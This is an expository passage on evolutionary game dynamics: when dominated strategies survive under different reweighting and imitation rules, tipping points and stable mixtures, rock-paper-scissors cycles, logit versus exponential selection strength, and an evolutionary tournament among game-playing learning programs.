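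### A dominated strategy that lives on

In the example with specialists, the opponents took turns for no stated reason. In a tournament, the population supplies the opponents, and *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1992) showed that it can produce such fluctuations by itself. The paper added a fourth strategy, called Safe here, to rock-paper-scissors.

| Points to | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors | against Safe |
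|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.1 |
| Paper | 2.35 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Scissors | 0 | 2.35 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Safe | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

An equal mixture of Rock, Paper and Scissors earns 3.35/3, or about 1.117, against each of the three and 0.1 against Safe. It therefore strictly dominates Safe, and Safe is not the best reply to any population. But Dekel and Scotchmer proved that under proportional reweighting with C = 0, Safe's share goes to zero only if Rock, Paper and Scissors start with exactly equal shares.

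When Safe becomes rare, the cycle among Rock, Paper and Scissors brings it back. With these payoffs and this rule, rock-paper-scissors spirals outwards, so the population keeps returning to states in which one of the three is nearly absent. In a population of 49.5% Rock, 49.5% Paper and 1% Safe, for example, Paper earns 1.66, Safe 1.09 and Rock 0.50, and the average is 1.08. Safe earns much less than Paper, but its share grows because it earns slightly more than the average. The same happens when Safe is rare in any mixture of just two of the three strategies, because the average there is at most 1.0875 and Safe earns 1.1.

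Once Safe is common, the population can get stuck in a different cycle. Rock and Safe alone settle at half each, both earning 0.55. A few Paper players then earn 1.225, so their share more than doubles each round until Paper has replaced Rock and the population is near half Paper and half Safe. Scissors earned only 0.05 while Rock was common, so its share fell to about an eleventh of its previous value each round, and it takes about three times as long to return as Paper did. Each stage of the cycle lasts about three times as long as the one before, and Safe holds around half the population throughout. Everyone earns 0.55 on average, about half of what an equal mixture of Rock, Paper and Scissors would give.

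Exponential reweighting breaks this cycle. When Rock and Safe are at half each, Paper's payoff is 0.675 above average and Scissors' is 0.5 below. Because the rule uses these differences directly, Scissors' share shrinks by a smaller factor than Paper's grows, and the stages get shorter until the population leaves the cycle. Safe then dies out, as proved above.

In *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) used games from the same family as Dekel and Scotchmer's to study continuous-time rules in which a strategy with payoff u grows at a rate f(u) instead of u. They showed that strictly dominated pure strategies die out if the rule is convex monotonic, meaning that whenever a mixture earns more than a pure strategy, the mixture's average growth rate is also higher, and that this condition is essentially necessary. As Viossat explains, if f is not convex,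 the payoffs for winning, drawing and losing can be chosen so that the population approaches a cycle like the one above, in which the dominated fourth strategy always has a positive share. The replicator equation meets the condition because its f is linear, but proportional reweighting in separate rounds does not, because its growth rate depends on the logarithm of the payoff, which is concave.

A large enough background fitness C removes the problem in any particular game. With Dekel and Scotchmer's payoffs, C = 27 is enough to make Safe die out from every starting mixture that contains all four strategies. But for any C chosen in advance, there is some game in which a dominated strategy survives.

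Whether Safe survives also depends on which programs are entered. If someone enters a program that plays Rock, Paper and Scissors at random with equal chances, that single entry dominates Safe. Under proportional reweighting with C = 0, Safe's share then falls by at least 1.5% per round relative to that program's, and Safe dies out. Dekel and Scotchmer proved more generally that dominated strategies disappear if the starting population contains all possible mixtures.

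Smarter opponents don't necessarily have the same effect. In their second example, half of the population always plays Safe, and the other half plays the best reply to the previous round. The best repliers all choose the same move, so they draw with each other and earn 1, less than the 1.117 that an equal mixture would earn. Both groups average 0.55, so their shares stay equal. Exponential reweighting gives the same result, because the payoffs are equal and no strategy in this population dominates Safe.

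### When players can take up unused strategies

All of these rules multiply old shares, whereas many models of people choosing strategies let players switch to one that nobody else is using. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) proved in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* that this can let dominated strategies survive. Their result covers strategies dominated by a single other strategy, and eliminating those is a much weaker requirement than eliminating strategies dominated by a mixture.

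Their argument starts with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −2. Under the rules they consider, the population cycles forever. They then add Twin, a copy of Scissors, and the two end up with equal shares. Finally, they subtract a small amount from all of Twin's payoffs, so that Scissors strictly dominates it. The cycle shifts slightly but doesn't disappear, and Twin keeps a share of the population.

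One of these rules is the Smith dynamic, in which a player picks a strategy at random from the full list and switches only if it earns a higher payoff, with a probability proportional to the gain. When Paper is common, Scissors and Twin both earn much more than Paper, so Paper players switch to them at nearly equal rates. Players also leave Twin for Scissors, but only at a rate proportional to the small gap d. If the population settled down, this slow outflow would eventually eliminate Twin. But the population keeps cycling, so players keep switching to Twin.

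Hofbauer and Sandholm measured how large Twin's disadvantage, d, can be while its share still repeatedly reaches a given level. Under the Smith dynamic, Twin's share still reaches 10% when d = 0.31 and 1% when d = 0.66, which are large gaps in a game whose payoffs run from −2 to 1. Under the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic, in which players compare a strategy's payoff with the population average instead of their own payoff, the corresponding limits are 0.14 and 0.22.

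The main theorem covers every continuous-time rule that meets four conditions:

- **Continuity:** small changes in payoffs or shares cause only small changes in how the shares move.
- **Positive correlation:** whenever shares are moving, higher payoffs tend to go with faster growth.
- **Nash stationarity:** the shares stop moving only at a Nash equilibrium.
- **Innovation:** if an unused strategy is a best reply and the population isn't at a Nash equilibrium, some players take it up.

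For every such rule, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy keeps a share above some fixed positive level from most starting mixtures. The theorem doesn't imply that this happens in most games. Under these rules, a population can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody plays a strictly dominated strategy, so such a strategy can survive only if the population never settles.

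The theorem does not apply to the replicator equation and other standard imitation rules because they never introduce an unused strategy, which violates the last two conditions. It also does not apply to the best-reply rule, under which players always switch to the best current strategy. That rule violates continuity and eliminates dominated strategies directly.

Hofbauer and Sandholm argue that the success of imitation rules in eliminating worse strategies is fragile. Imitation keeps the ratio between Scissors and an exact copy, Twin, constant, so any disadvantage to Twin steadily pushes it towards extinction. If some other force pulls the two shares together, a small disadvantage only moves the balance point. Hofbauer and Sandholm tested this by combining 90% replicator dynamics with 10% Smith dynamics in a game where a loss has a payoff of −1.1, and Twin survived.

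Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that sensible people would avoid a strategy they knew to be dominated. But they point out that players in a large game may not know the payoff of every strategy in every situation, and may never notice that one strategy dominates another.

Logit rules don't satisfy all four conditions, because their rest points generally aren't Nash equilibria, but they still give every strategy a positive share. In every round, logit reweighting makes the ratio of Twin's share to that of Scissors exactly exp(−βd). With d = 0.05, Twin has 78% as many players as Scissors when β = 5, and 0.7% as many when β = 100. Hofbauer and Sandholm found that when d is very small and β is very large, Twin's share in the cycle repeatedly approaches 2/7, even when only part of the population revises at a time. A strategy that a mixture strictly dominates also keeps a share, but it can never be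 the most common entry, because the weighted-sum argument shows that some strategy in the mixture always has a larger new share.

### When imitation is biased

Mertikopoulos and Viossat extended the fragility argument by showing that dominated strategies can survive even when players only copy each other. They changed the step in standard imitation rules where a player considers copying one randomly chosen person.

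Under one imitation rule, a player who wants to switch makes up to m tries to find somebody using a different strategy, then copies that person with a probability proportional to that person's payoff. Users of common strategies often meet people who play the same way, so extra tries make them more likely to find an alternative. Users of rare strategies usually find one on the first try and gain little from more tries. The rule therefore favours rare strategies.

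With two strategies and constant payoffs, the worse one survives if it earns more than 1/m of what the better one earns. When m = 2 and the payoffs are 3 and 2.5, its share settles at 36.4%, close to its 37.8% share under logit reweighting with β = 1. When m = 1, the rule is ordinary imitation, and the worse strategy dies out.

Imitation can also favour common strategies, so under pure imitation a strictly better strategy can go extinct just because it was less popular at the start. Suppose each player meets three others, considers the strategy that most of them use, and copies it with a probability proportional to its payoff. With payoffs of 3 and 2.5, the worse strategy takes over completely if it starts with more than about 59% of the population.

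Under both of these rules, players sometimes switch to a strategy that earns less than their own. If players instead switch only to strategies that earn more, a dominated strategy can't survive in a two-strategy game, because nobody would move to it. Mertikopoulos and Viossat proved that dominated strategies can still survive in larger games where the population keeps cycling. In some four-strategy games, the dominated strategy's share stays close to one half or higher when the bias favours rare strategies, and close to 100% when it favours common ones.

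Limited information can also keep worse strategies in use. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, studied players who try out some strategies against random opponents and adopt whichever earned the most. If players test only some of the available strategies, the population can rest at a point where some of them use strictly dominated strategies. If they test each strategy enough times, a strictly dominant strategy takes over from any starting point.

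In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that each player who reconsiders tests Cooperate once and Defect once, then adopts the one with the higher payoff. Cooperate wins only if its test met a cooperator and Defect's test met a defector, which has probability x_C(1 − x_C). The share of cooperators then falls at the rate x_C². It falls from 50% to 1% in 98 units of time, where one unit is the time in which each player reconsiders once on average. If players always chose the best reply, the same decline would take about four units.

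The elimination theorems still hold for a tournament whose organiser applies the exponential formula exactly. These results matter when the formula is a model of people or programs that choose their own strategies, because a small change in how they choose can reverse the conclusion that strictly worse strategies die out.

### Weakly dominated strategies

If A only weakly dominates B, the gap between their payoffs can be zero, so the proof that B dies out no longer works. Under exponential reweighting, the logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's rises each round by β times the current gap. B dies out if these gaps add up to infinity, but can survive if their sum is finite.

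A strictly worse strategy can die out slowly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strategy A earns 1 against A and strategy B earns 0, while both earn 100 against B. The payoff gap equals A's share of the population, so it widens as A spreads. With β = 1 and a starting share of 1%, A needs a little over 100 rounds to reach half the population, compared with 10 when the gap is a constant 0.5, and then takes over.

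B can also survive if the opponents that punish it die out first. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma of ten moves per match, with Axelrod's values and payoffs averaged per move. The entries are Always Cooperate, Always Defect and tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Always Cooperate and tit for tat earn 3 against each other and against themselves. Against Always Defect, Always Cooperate earns 0, while tit for tat loses only the first move and earns 0.9. Tit for tat therefore weakly dominates Always Cooperate. Always Defect earns 5 against Always Cooperate, 1.4 against tit for tat and 1 against itself. Exponential reweighting with β = 1 gives:

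| Share after | Always Cooperate | Tit for tat | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 rounds | 19.1% | 37.1% | 43.8% |
| 4 rounds | 12.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| 6 rounds | 10.2% | 75.4% | 14.4% |
| 10 rounds | 9.9% | 90.0% | 0.2% |

Always Cooperate loses ground to tit for tat only while there are defectors to exploit it. By round ten the defectors are nearly gone, and Always Cooperate's share stays at 9.9%. That final share depends on the whole history of the tournament, and it would have been smaller if defectors had been more common or had lasted longer.

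Mertikopoulos and Sandholm proved a general version for players who learn from cumulative payoffs in continuous time. Either the weakly dominated strategy dies out, or every combination of opposing strategies against which it does strictly worse than the strategy that dominates it dies out, or both. Weakly dominated strategies also keep a share in the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, the tournament that Glass analysed with logit reweighting.

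Game theorists often simplify a game by repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies, including any that become weakly dominated after earlier removals. The example shows that reweighting doesn't always select against these strategies. Bernergård and Mohlin, in *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies*, give conditions under which the replicator equation and related imitation rules do select against them. They apply these conditions to price competition between two firms and to auctions in which the highest bidder pays their own bid.

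## What happens when the best strategy depends on what the others play?

In most games, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, the strategy that earns the most can change with how common each strategy is. With two strategies, only a few outcomes are possible.

Let x be the share of the first strategy. When players meet at random, both payoffs change along straight lines as x changes, so the gap between them does too:

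u_1 − u_2 = A − Bx

The number A is the first strategy's lead when almost nobody uses it, and A − B is its lead when almost everybody does. Under the replicator equation, its share x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(A − Bx), so the share grows whenever the lead, A − Bx, is positive.

| First strategy against second | A | B | Lead when common, A − B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect against Cooperate | 2 | 1 | 1 | Defect takes over |
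| Tit for tat against Always Defect, ten moves | −0.1 | −1.7 | 1.6 | tipping point at 5.9% |
| Hawk against Dove, V = 2 and C = 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | stable mixture at 50% |

If A and A − B have the same sign, one strategy has the higher payoff whatever the population's mix, and it takes over. If they have opposite signs, the payoffs are equal at x* = A/B. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, classify two-strategy games the same way and add a neutral case, where A and B are both zero and selection never changes the shares.

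### Tipping points and stable mixtures

When the first strategy does worse than the other while rare and better while common, x* is a tipping point. In ten-move matches, tit for tat loses the first move to every defector and makes up for it only when it meets another tit for tat player. If its share is below 5.9%, such meetings are too rare and it dies out, but above that it takes over. With 200 moves per match, the first move matters less, and the tipping point drops to 0.25%.

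The tipping point divides the starting shares into two basins of attraction, each the set of starting shares from which the population ends at a given rest point. Game theorists call the strategy with the larger basin risk dominant, and it may not be the one with the highest payoff when everybody uses it. Suppose that two players who both hunt stag earn 4 each, a player who hunts stag alone earns 0, and a player who hunts hare always earns 3. Players are better off if everybody hunts stag than if everybody hunts hare, but the population ends up all hunting stag only if more than 75% do so at the start.

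When the first strategy earns more than the second while rare and less while common, x* is a stable mixture. In the Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and C = 4, exponential reweighting with β = 1 raises the share of Hawks from 10% to 19.8%, 31.1%, 39.7%, 44.7% and 47.4% over five rounds. At 50%, both strategies earn 0.5, so neither takes over, although everyone would earn twice as much in a population of only Doves. The same pattern can arise when using a skill carries a payoff penalty. Very strong selection can make the population overshoot the mixture instead of settling there.

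Logit reweighting shifts the mixture away from the point where payoffs are equal. With V = 1 and C = 4, payoffs are equal at 25% Hawks, but logit reweighting with β = 1 settles at 41.7% Hawks, because weak selection pulls all shares towards equality.

### Two equally good strategies

The simplest game with a tipping point is the matching game described earlier, which pays each player 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The gap is 2x − 1, so the strategy used by more than half of the population has the higher payoff.

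Under exponential reweighting, any strategy that starts above one half takes over. With β = 1, a strategy that starts at 51% reaches 99% by round 13, while the other falls from 49% to 1%. β affects only how many rounds this takes. The two strategies are equally good, so a finding that one of them "emerged" reflects only which one started slightly ahead.

Logit reweighting with β = 1 does the opposite and removes the lead:

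| First strategy's share, β = 1 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 90% | 95.2% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Logit | 90% | 69.0% | 59.4% | 54.7% |

Recall that this game has a single logit rest point up to β = 2 and three above it. The threshold is 2 because each round of logit reweighting multiplies a small distance from one half by β/2, which shrinks it when β is below 2 and widens it when β is above 2. The two lopsided rest points move apart quickly as β increases:

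| β | Rest points (first strategy's share) |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | 50% |
| 2.1 | 31.5%, 50%, 68.5% |
| 2.5 | 14.5%, 50%, 85.5% |
| 5 | 0.7%, 50%, 99.3% |

If β = 5 and both strategies start at exactly 50%, they coexist indefinitely. If one starts at 51% instead, it reaches 99% by the sixth round.

Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, solved for the logit rest points of every two-strategy game. Games in which one strategy dominates, and games with a stable mixture, have a single rest point at every β. Games with a tipping point have one rest point when β is low and three when it is high. As β grows, the rest points approach all of the game's Nash equilibria. In games with more than two strategies, they may approach only some of them.

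The change is less symmetrical when matching on one strategy pays more than matching on the other. Suppose matching on the first strategy pays 2 and matching on the second pays 1. The payoffs are equal when the first strategy has one third of the population, and under exponential reweighting that is the tipping point whatever β is. Under logit reweighting there is only one rest point until β reaches about 3.1, and the better strategy is more common there. With β = 1, it ends up with 80.4% of the population from any start. With β = 3.5, there are two stable rest points, where the better strategy has 4.7% and 99.9% of the population, and the tipping point between them is at 20.3%. Stronger selection can therefore leave a population stuck on the worse strategy.

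Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, proved a similar result for games with any number of strategies, in continuous time. If β is low enough, the population approaches the same single rest point from every start. If β is high enough, every strict Nash equilibrium, meaning one where any switch would lower a player's payoff, has a stable rest point close to it. A game with several strict equilibria must therefore gain rest points as β rises from low to high. Two organisers can get different results from the same entries and starting shares just because they chose different values of β.

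### Rock-paper-scissors

With three strategies, a population may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −s. Paper does best when most of the population plays Rock, Scissors when most play Paper, and Rock when most play Scissors. As each strategy spreads, it gives the next one the advantage, so none can take over permanently.

The payoffs are equal when each strategy has one third of the population. We can tell whether a population approaches that point by tracking the product of the three shares, P = x_R × x_P × x_S, which is largest when the shares are equal and zero if any strategy is missing. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of each share grows at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff minus the average payoff, so the logarithm of P grows at a rate equal to the sum of the three payoffs minus three times the average.

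Against any opponent, one of the three strategies wins, one draws and one loses, so the three payoffs always add up to 1 − s. Two players with different strategies also earn 1 − s between them, and two with the same strategy earn nothing. The average payoff is therefore (1 − s) × q, where q is x_R x_P + x_P x_S + x_S x_R. Together:

rate of change of ln P = (1 − s) × (1 − 3q)

The second bracket equals half the sum of the squared differences between the shares. It is positive unless all three shares are equal, so the direction depends only on s:

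- If a loss costs less than a win pays (s below 1), P rises and the population spirals in to one third each.
- If they are equal (s = 1), P never changes and the population circles forever.
- If a loss costs more (s above 1), P falls and the population spirals out towards the edges, where one strategy at a time has nearly everyone.

When s = 1, the starting shares set the size of the circle. From 50% Rock, 30% Paper and 20% Scissors, each share swings between 17.7% and 51.9%. From 80%, 10% and 10%, each swings between 3.4% and 80%. But over a full circle, every strategy averages one third. Each share ends where it began, so its average growth is zero. The average payoffs must therefore be equal, which happens only when the average shares are one third each.

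When s is above 1, a snapshot of the shares can be badly misleading. With s = 2, suppose nearly everyone plays Rock. Paper's share grows at a rate of 1 while Scissors' share shrinks at a rate of 2, so once Paper has replaced Rock, Scissors needs twice as long to recover as Paper did. Each strategy therefore holds nearly the whole population for about twice as long as the one before it. A tournament that stops during one of these long periods will appear to have had a takeover, and the apparent winner depends on when it stops. The shares never settle down, even when averaged over time.

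Win and loss payoffs can differ across the three pairings. Hofbauer and Sigmund give Zeeman's general test, which sets draws to zero and compares the product of the three winning payoffs with the product of the three losses. The population spirals in if the first product is larger, circles if the two are equal, and spirals out if the second is larger. For Dekel and Scotchmer's payoffs, the test predicts an inward spiral, since a win pays 1.35 more than a draw and a loss only 1 less. The outward spiral in their example, however, comes from the large steps of proportional reweighting.

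Raising a strategy's payoff doesn't necessarily make it more common either. In the version with s = 1, suppose Rock earns 2 instead of 1 when it beats Scissors. The population now spirals in to a rest point where Rock still has one third. Paper, which beats Rock, rises to 41.7%, because it must be common enough to hold Rock's payoff down. Scissors falls to 25%, although it loses no more to Rock than before.

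Zeeman's classification of the three-strategy replicator equation has 33 patterns, not counting special cases such as exact ties. Hofbauer and Sigmund consider a complete list for four strategies out of reach, and simulations with four have produced chaos. With any number of strategies, if no mixture containing all of them gives each the same payoff, then under the replicator equation at least one strategy is eventually always nearly absent.

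### Starting shares and the list of entries

Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, analyse a three-strategy game that Haruvy and Stahl used in experiments with people:

| Points to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Strategy 2 | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| Strategy 3 | 70 | 25 | 35 |

A population can settle on strategy 2 or strategy 3, but not on strategy 1, because strategy 3 does better against strategy 1 than strategy 1 does against itself. If only strategies 2 and 3 enter, strategy 2 takes over whenever it starts above 25% of the population. Exponential reweighting with β = 0.1 brings it from an equal share to 99.3% in two rounds.

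If strategy 1 is added and all three strategies start at one third, strategy 1 has the highest payoff at first and grows to 63.5% in two rounds. Strategy 3 does well against strategy 1, but strategy 2 earns only 30 against it and falls to 4.4% in the same two rounds. Strategy 3 then replaces strategy 1, reaching 98.4% after ten rounds. Strategy 1 eventually dies out, but adding it changes the winner from strategy 2 to strategy 3.

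One way to measure how much depends on the start is to sample many starting mixtures:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each strategy, take minus its logarithm, and divide each result by their sum. This makes every possible set of shares equally likely. (Dividing the original random numbers by their sum would give too many near-equal mixtures.)
2. Run the reweighting rule until the shares stop moving, or for a fixed number of rounds if they don't.
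3. Record where the population ended, or that it was still moving, and count how often each result occurs.

The fraction of starts that lead to a result estimates the size of its basin. With 1,000 starts, an estimate of 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and there is a 37% chance of missing a basin that covers 0.1% of starts. The fractions don't predict how often each result will occur in real tournaments unless those tournaments start at random. With ten strategies, a random start gives a particular strategy more than half of the population only once in 512 draws on average, so a strategy that needs a majority to spread will seem very unlikely to take over, even if most organisers would begin with everyone using it.

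The reweighting rule can change the basins too. In games with two strategies, Golman and Page note, the replicator equation and the best-reply rule always take the population in the same direction. They also nearly agree in the game above. Under the best-reply rule strategy 2 takes over from one eighth of starting mixtures, and under the replicator equation from slightly more. But Golman and Page also constructed three-strategy games in which the two rules lead to different winners from almost every start. One member of the family has these payoffs:

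| Points to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | −5 | −0.2 |
| Strategy 2 | −123 | 2 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the three strategies start with equal shares, strategy 3 is the best reply because the other two lose points. Under the best-reply rule, players move to strategy 3, and strategies 1 and 2 shrink at the same rate. Once strategy 1's share falls below 1.6%, strategy 2 loses little to it, becomes the best reply and takes over. Under the replicator equation, strategy 2 dies out first because its losses are enormous. Strategy 1 loses far less than the average, so it grows from the beginning and eventually makes up the whole population.

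Golman and Page admit that such payoffs are unlikely in practice, and they offer a more natural example, a stag hunt with two extra strategies, a predator and its naive victim. Under the best-reply rule, players quickly switch to the predator strategy. By the time the victims are gone, too few cooperators remain for cooperation to be worthwhile, and the population settles on the safe option. Under the replicator equation, it usually settles on cooperation. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* reports the same tendency more broadly, with imitation leading to cooperation more often than learning from beliefs about others. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* shows that mixing the rules doesn't simply average their results, since in some coordination games even a few players using a second rule can change where the population ends.

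Game theorists had hoped that evolutionary models would show which of several Nash equilibria to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that they haven't done so so far.

### An early test with learning programs

Airiau, Saha and Sen (2007), in *Evolutionary Tournament-Based Comparison of Learning and Non-Learning Algorithms for Iterated Games*, ran evolutionary tournaments between nine programs. The programs played 57 games with two players, each with two moves. In these games, each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4, and no outcome is both players' favourite. Every pair of programs played each game 1,000 times in each role, and a program's score was the average rank of its outcomes. Treating ranks as points is a simplification, because ranks only give an order.

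Five of the programs matter most here. FP (fictitious play) assumes that the opponent will keep playing each move as often as it has so far, and plays the best reply. BR plays the best reply to the opponent's last move. BRFP predicts what FP would do and plays the best reply to that. Saby, the winner of a student competition, estimates how the opponent responds to its own previous move. Bully doesn't learn, but is designed to lead learning opponents to moves that benefit it.

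| Points to | against FP | against Saby | against BR | against BRFP | against Bully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP | 2.950 | 2.950 | 3.027 | 2.999 | 3.081 |
| Saby | 3.090 | 2.986 | 3.040 | 2.934 | 3.080 |
| BR | 3.016 | 2.995 | 2.901 | 2.919 | 3.081 |
| BRFP | 3.040 | 3.122 | 3.133 | 2.906 | 2.797 |
| Bully | 3.116 | 3.116 | 3.116 | 2.871 | 2.696 |

FP won the round robin with an average of 3.014. The evolutionary tournaments had 10,000 agents that switched to more successful programs between generations. Airiau and colleagues saved computing time by drawing the scores at random around the values in the head-to-head table instead of replaying the matches.

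The first population contained BR and three other simple programs in equal numbers, and BR took over. When 1% of the agents began with a program that plays a Nash equilibrium of each game, that program took over. When 1% began with FP and the rest were split equally among the Nash program and the four simple ones, no program took over. The Nash program spread at first but died out, and the population settled at 65.6% FP and 34.4% BR.

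The formula from the start of this section gives the same mixture. FP's lead over BR is 3.027 − 2.901 = 0.126 when FP is rare and 2.950 − 3.016 = −0.066 when it is common. So A = 0.126, B = 0.192, and FP's share is A/B = 65.6%. At that share, FP and BR both earn 2.976, while the Nash program would earn 2.914.

The mixture is stable only against the programs that were present. Saby would earn 3.073 against it and could invade. When Airiau and colleagues added small numbers of both Saby and BRFP, the population moved to a mixture of 58.1% BRFP, 21.8% FP (the round-robin winner) and 20.1% Saby.

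Bully outscored every other program in direct matches, but it died out when all nine programs were present. Against the final mixture it earns 2.974, slightly less than the 2.979 that the three survivors earn. In a population without BRFP, a small number of Bullies survived alongside Saby and BR. Bully earns 3.116 against either of them but only 2.696 against itself, so it does well only while it is rare.

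Airiau and colleagues repeated the tournament with all nine programs under three selection rules. Two compared pairs of agents and reached the mixture in about 200 and 300 generations. The third was equivalent to proportional reweighting with C = 0 in a finite population. It took more than 1,200 generations because the scores were close together, so their ratios were close to one. The final mixture was about the same each time, which suggests it came from the payoff table rather than a particular rule. But all three rules favour programs that are already common, so the test doesn't cover rules like logit reweighting.

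*Dynamics of strategy distribution in iterated games*, an earlier version of the study, describes how an early leader can cause its own defeat. The researchers started a single BR agent among 3,000 others, divided equally between random play, tit for tat and a cautious program called MaxiMin. At first MaxiMin spread by exploiting the other two. This eliminated tit for tat, which had been holding BR back, and BR then overtook MaxiMin and came to dominate the population.

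That version also produced a mixture of FP and BR, but about half of the population used each. Its matches lasted 100 moves, and only the last 50 counted. The same two programs thus settled at 50% or 66% depending on how the organisers scored the matches. The payoff gaps behind both figures are at most 0.13 points on a scale from 1 to 4, so small changes in scoring can easily shift the balance.

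## Can strong selection keep a population from settling?

FP and BR earn the same payoff when 65.6% of the population uses FP, but the population may not settle at that mixture. Every reweighting rule uses payoffs calculated from the shares before the round. If β is large, the rule can respond to those payoffs so strongly that it pushes the population past the mixture.

In the Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and C = 4, exponential reweighting with β = 1 moved the population steadily from 10% Hawks towards 50%, where Hawks and Doves have equal payoffs. The table shows the share of Hawks from the same start under stronger selection.

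| Rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = 3 | 10% | 55.1% | 47.5% | 51.3% | 49.4% |
| Exponential, β = 5 | 10% | 85.8% | 14.4% | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| Logit, β = 3 | 10% | 91.7% | 7.6% | 92.7% | 7.2% |

With β = 3, exponential reweighting overshoots 50% Hawks every round, but by about half as much each time. With β = 5, the first jump leaves so many Hawks that Doves do far better in the next round, and the population swings back almost as far. It ends up alternating between 14.5% and 85.5% Hawks forever.

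*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect among commuters who choose between two roads. Drivers on the congested road all have a reason to switch, and if they switch together, they congest the other road. Travel time on each road grows with its traffic, so adding commuters has the same effect as raising β. However slowly the drivers learn, a large enough number of them will overshoot.

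### The limits on β

The payoff gap A − Bx can also be written as B(x* − x), where x* = A/B is the share at which payoffs are equal. Exponential reweighting multiplies the odds by exp(β × gap), so in logarithms:

new log odds = old log odds + βB(x* − x)

Suppose the share is a small distance d above x*. The log odds then fall by βBd. Near x*, a small change in the log odds changes the share by x*(1 − x*) times as much, so the new distance is:

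d × (1 − βB x*(1 − x*))

If βB x*(1 − x*) is below 1, the population approaches x* from one side. If it is between 1 and 2, the population crosses x* every round but gets closer each time. If it is above 2, the population ends the round further from x* than it started, so exponential reweighting settles only if the value is below 2. In the Hawk-Dove game above, B = 2 and x* = 0.5, so the population settles only if β is below 4.

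Logit reweighting drops the old log odds, so the new log odds are βB(x* − x). One update turns a small distance d from the rule's rest point r into −βB r(1 − r)d, so the rule settles only if βB r(1 − r) is below 1. In the same game, it settles only if β is below 2. With V = 1 and C = 4, the limit on β is about 2.1, where the logit rest point is 37.2% Hawks. For exponential reweighting with the same V and C, the limit is 5.3.

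For FP and BR, B is only 0.192, so their mixture is stable under exponential reweighting up to β = 46 and under logit reweighting up to about 21. If the organisers had summed the scores from the 57 games instead of averaging them, the exponential limit would have been β = 0.8.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, study the rule that carries over a fraction λ of each strategy's accumulated score. This rule multiplies the distance by λ − βB r(1 − r), so the limit on βB r(1 − r) is 1 + λ, which is 2 for exponential reweighting (λ = 1) and 1 for logit reweighting (λ = 0). They note that laboratory studies often find that people respond to payoffs strongly enough to make instability a real possibility, and also that people discount the past.

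The population is more stable when only some players choose again each round. If a fraction m of players apply the logit formula and the others keep their strategies, βB r(1 − r) can rise to 2/m − 1 before the equilibrium becomes unstable. This limit is 19 when one player in ten revises each round, compared with 1 when everyone does.

### Three rules with the same small-step limit

Under the replicator equation, a population with two strategies and a stable mixture always approaches that mixture, in which the first strategy has share x*. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos asked whether three rules that reduce to this equation at small step sizes also approach x* at large ones. In their game, players earn nothing if they choose the same option as their opponent. Otherwise, each earns a gain that depends on the option they chose. The share x* is the first option's gain divided by the sum of the two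 gains.

| Rule | Settles at x* | At larger steps |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | at every step size | still settles |
| Pairwise imitation | when step × x*(1 − x*) is at most 2 | can cycle if x* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and become chaotic if x* is between 44.4% and 55.6% |
| Exponential | when step × x*(1 − x*) is at most 2 | two-step cycle if the gains are equal, otherwise eventually chaos |

The step corresponds to β, and the table applies when the two gains add up to one. Otherwise, the step must first be multiplied by their sum, B in the notation above. For x* = 45%, the equilibrium loses stability at a step of 2/(0.45 × 0.55), or about 8.08. The caption of one of their diagrams gives 22/9, about 2.4, which is an arithmetic error.

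Proportional reweighting doesn't overshoot because, with two strategies and no negative payoffs, higher odds before a round never lead to lower odds after it. A population that starts below x* therefore never rises above it. In this game, the rule with C = 0 reaches x* in one round. The guarantee doesn't extend to three strategies, since the population in Dekel and Scotchmer's game spirals outward.

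Power reweighting can also keep a population from settling. Suppose both gains are 1, so each option's payoff is the share of the population using the other. If 10% uses the first option, the payoffs are 0.9 and 0.1. Squaring them makes the first option's new share 0.1 × 0.81 / (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01), which is 90%. The next round brings it back to 10%, and the share keeps alternating between these two values. In this game, the population settles when the exponent is between 0 and 2, but not when it is above 2.

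The table's results for pairwise imitation, in which players may copy someone who is earning more, require steps of at least 8. If each player compares payoffs with one other player per round, a step above 2 would make some copying probabilities exceed one. So the instability requires players to switch much faster than the usual account of imitation allows.

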